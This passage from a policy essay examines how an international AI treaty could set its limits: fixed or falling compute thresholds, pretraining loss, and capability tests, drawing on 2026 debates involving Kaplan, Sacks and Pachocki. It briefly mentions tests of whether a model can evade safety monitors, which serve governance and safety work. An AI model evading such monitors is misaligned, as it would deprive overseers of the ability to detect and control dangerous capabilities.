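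BackslashN thought the disclosure was very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because unmonitored computers might soon be able to produce dangerous models. Another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. Kaplan wrote about "most" models, so the strongest may have used more. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that newer methods would reduce this by a factor of three. If he is right, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have easily covered Fable 5.0, but a new model of the same ability would only just reach it.

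The figures are much weaker evidence against a lower threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations falls below a limit of 10²⁶ but exceeds one of 10²⁵ or less. The simplest reply to Kaplan's disclosure is therefore to lower the limit, which Americans were already arguing about. A bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress would treat models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, said this would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

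Sacks argued that 10²⁵ FLOPs was about 100 times below the compute of leading models, which he put at roughly 10²⁷, and that the costs would favour rich laboratories over small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakened the comparison, because most of the year's Claude models had used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, and possibly less than 10²⁵. But Sacks's worry about small companies remains valid, because computing gets cheaper and more of them will cross any fixed threshold each year. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many harmless developers and still miss some of the most capable models.

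### A threshold that falls

A treaty could instead lower its threshold on a schedule, to match improvements in training methods. If the compute needed to reach the same ability falls by a factor of g each year, a threshold that starts at T₀ should be T₀ ÷ gᵗ after t years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of g. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. Gundlach and colleagues estimated 3, and Amodei guessed 4 in 2025.

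| Years after adoption | Threshold if g = 3 | Threshold if g = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

Biden's order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in October 2023. Even on the slower assumption, it would have had to fall below 4 × 10²⁴ by October 2026 to keep covering models of the same ability. Most of the 2026 Claude models could have been well above that lower threshold.

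If states must agree by consensus on every reduction in the threshold, any of them can block one, as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement could block corrections to the entry on intrusion software. A schedule avoids this problem because the threshold falls automatically, and states need consensus only to stop it. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties review their threshold at least once a year, and the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think that thresholds may need revision every couple of months. Diplomats rarely work that fast, so an automatic rule with occasional reviews is more realistic.

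States would still dispute the rate. The two columns differ by a factor of more than two after three years, and a country with many small developers would prefer the slower decline. A falling threshold would also eventually cover ordinary equipment. Sixteen H100s can perform about 4 × 10²² operations in a month at full speed. A threshold that started at 10²⁶ would reach that level in about seven years if g were 3, or five and a half if it were 4. Inspectors would then have to monitor an enormous number of computers.

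Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers also disagree over whether to count post-training, which refines a model after its initial training, and the compute a model uses when it runs. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and a year later improves it with another 4 × 10²⁵. The company has broken a limit of 10²⁶ operations per model unless the improved version counts as a separate model. If a company trains a small model on a large model's answers, negotiators would also have to decide how much of the large model's compute to count toward the small model's total.

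### Measuring the model instead

Compute matters only as a rough guide to what a model can do, so another reply is to measure the model itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers refine it, with a lower loss meaning better prediction. Companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each limit only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called pretraining loss a good candidate for one such measure. Unlike a compute threshold, a loss limit would not need to change whenever someone found a more efficient way to train.

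Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code through trial and feedback. Faisal gives figures for four OpenAI models, including scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

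| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. It would also have encouraged companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so their numbers are not comparable. To use such a rule in a treaty, the United States and China would have to agree on one set of test texts and keep it secret, because a developer could change the result by training on the texts.

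Kaplan would rely more on what finished models can do. According to Faisal, Kaplan proposes a general capability score, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. Testing capabilities measures the danger more directly than counting operations does, and it would have flagged the Claude models that used little compute.

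It also brings the most difficult boundary disputes. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has points that always represent the same amount of improvement. The gap between GPT-4o's score of 127 and o3's 149 therefore cannot measure how much more dangerous o3 is, and a treaty limit of 150 would be hard to justify over one of 140 or 160.

Tests for a specific danger have a clearer meaning, but governments could still interpret the same result differently. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, with and without a model's help. Suppose 4 of 40 people succeed without the model and 9 of 40 succeed with it. One government could say that the model more than doubled the success rate, while another could say that 31 people still failed with the model's help and that the difference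 might be chance in groups this small.

Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that changing the wording of a test can change its result, and that Britain's AI institute does not think evaluations can certify a system as safe. Someone must therefore have the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil would make developers prove that their models are safe, while the researcher Luca Righetti looks for tests that would convince policymakers a model is dangerous. If the tests are weak, the choice between these approaches could by itself decide most cases. Developers also can't run the full set of tests until a model exists, and by then someone could steal it. A treaty based on tests would also require each government to let foreigners, or at least an international body, examine its best models, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

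For these reasons, compute will probably keep some role as the trigger for tests. A threshold used this way can be low, because a harmless model that crosses it is tested rather than banned. Sacks's objection would then be about the burden of testing, which governments can reduce by keeping the early tests short.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest limiting the compute that companies use to improve AI, whichever model it goes into. They want to exempt safety research and some product work, but they expect companies to relabel projects to qualify. Training a model to find flaws in software, for instance, could be a safety project, a product or a step towards a more capable model. They admit the boundaries are fuzzy and would rather count a harmless activity as an improvement than miss a real improvement. The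 simplest definition they consider would count all of an AI company's work. That might suit two governments that cannot closely inspect each other's laboratories, but it would restrict the safety research that a slower pace is supposed to leave time for.
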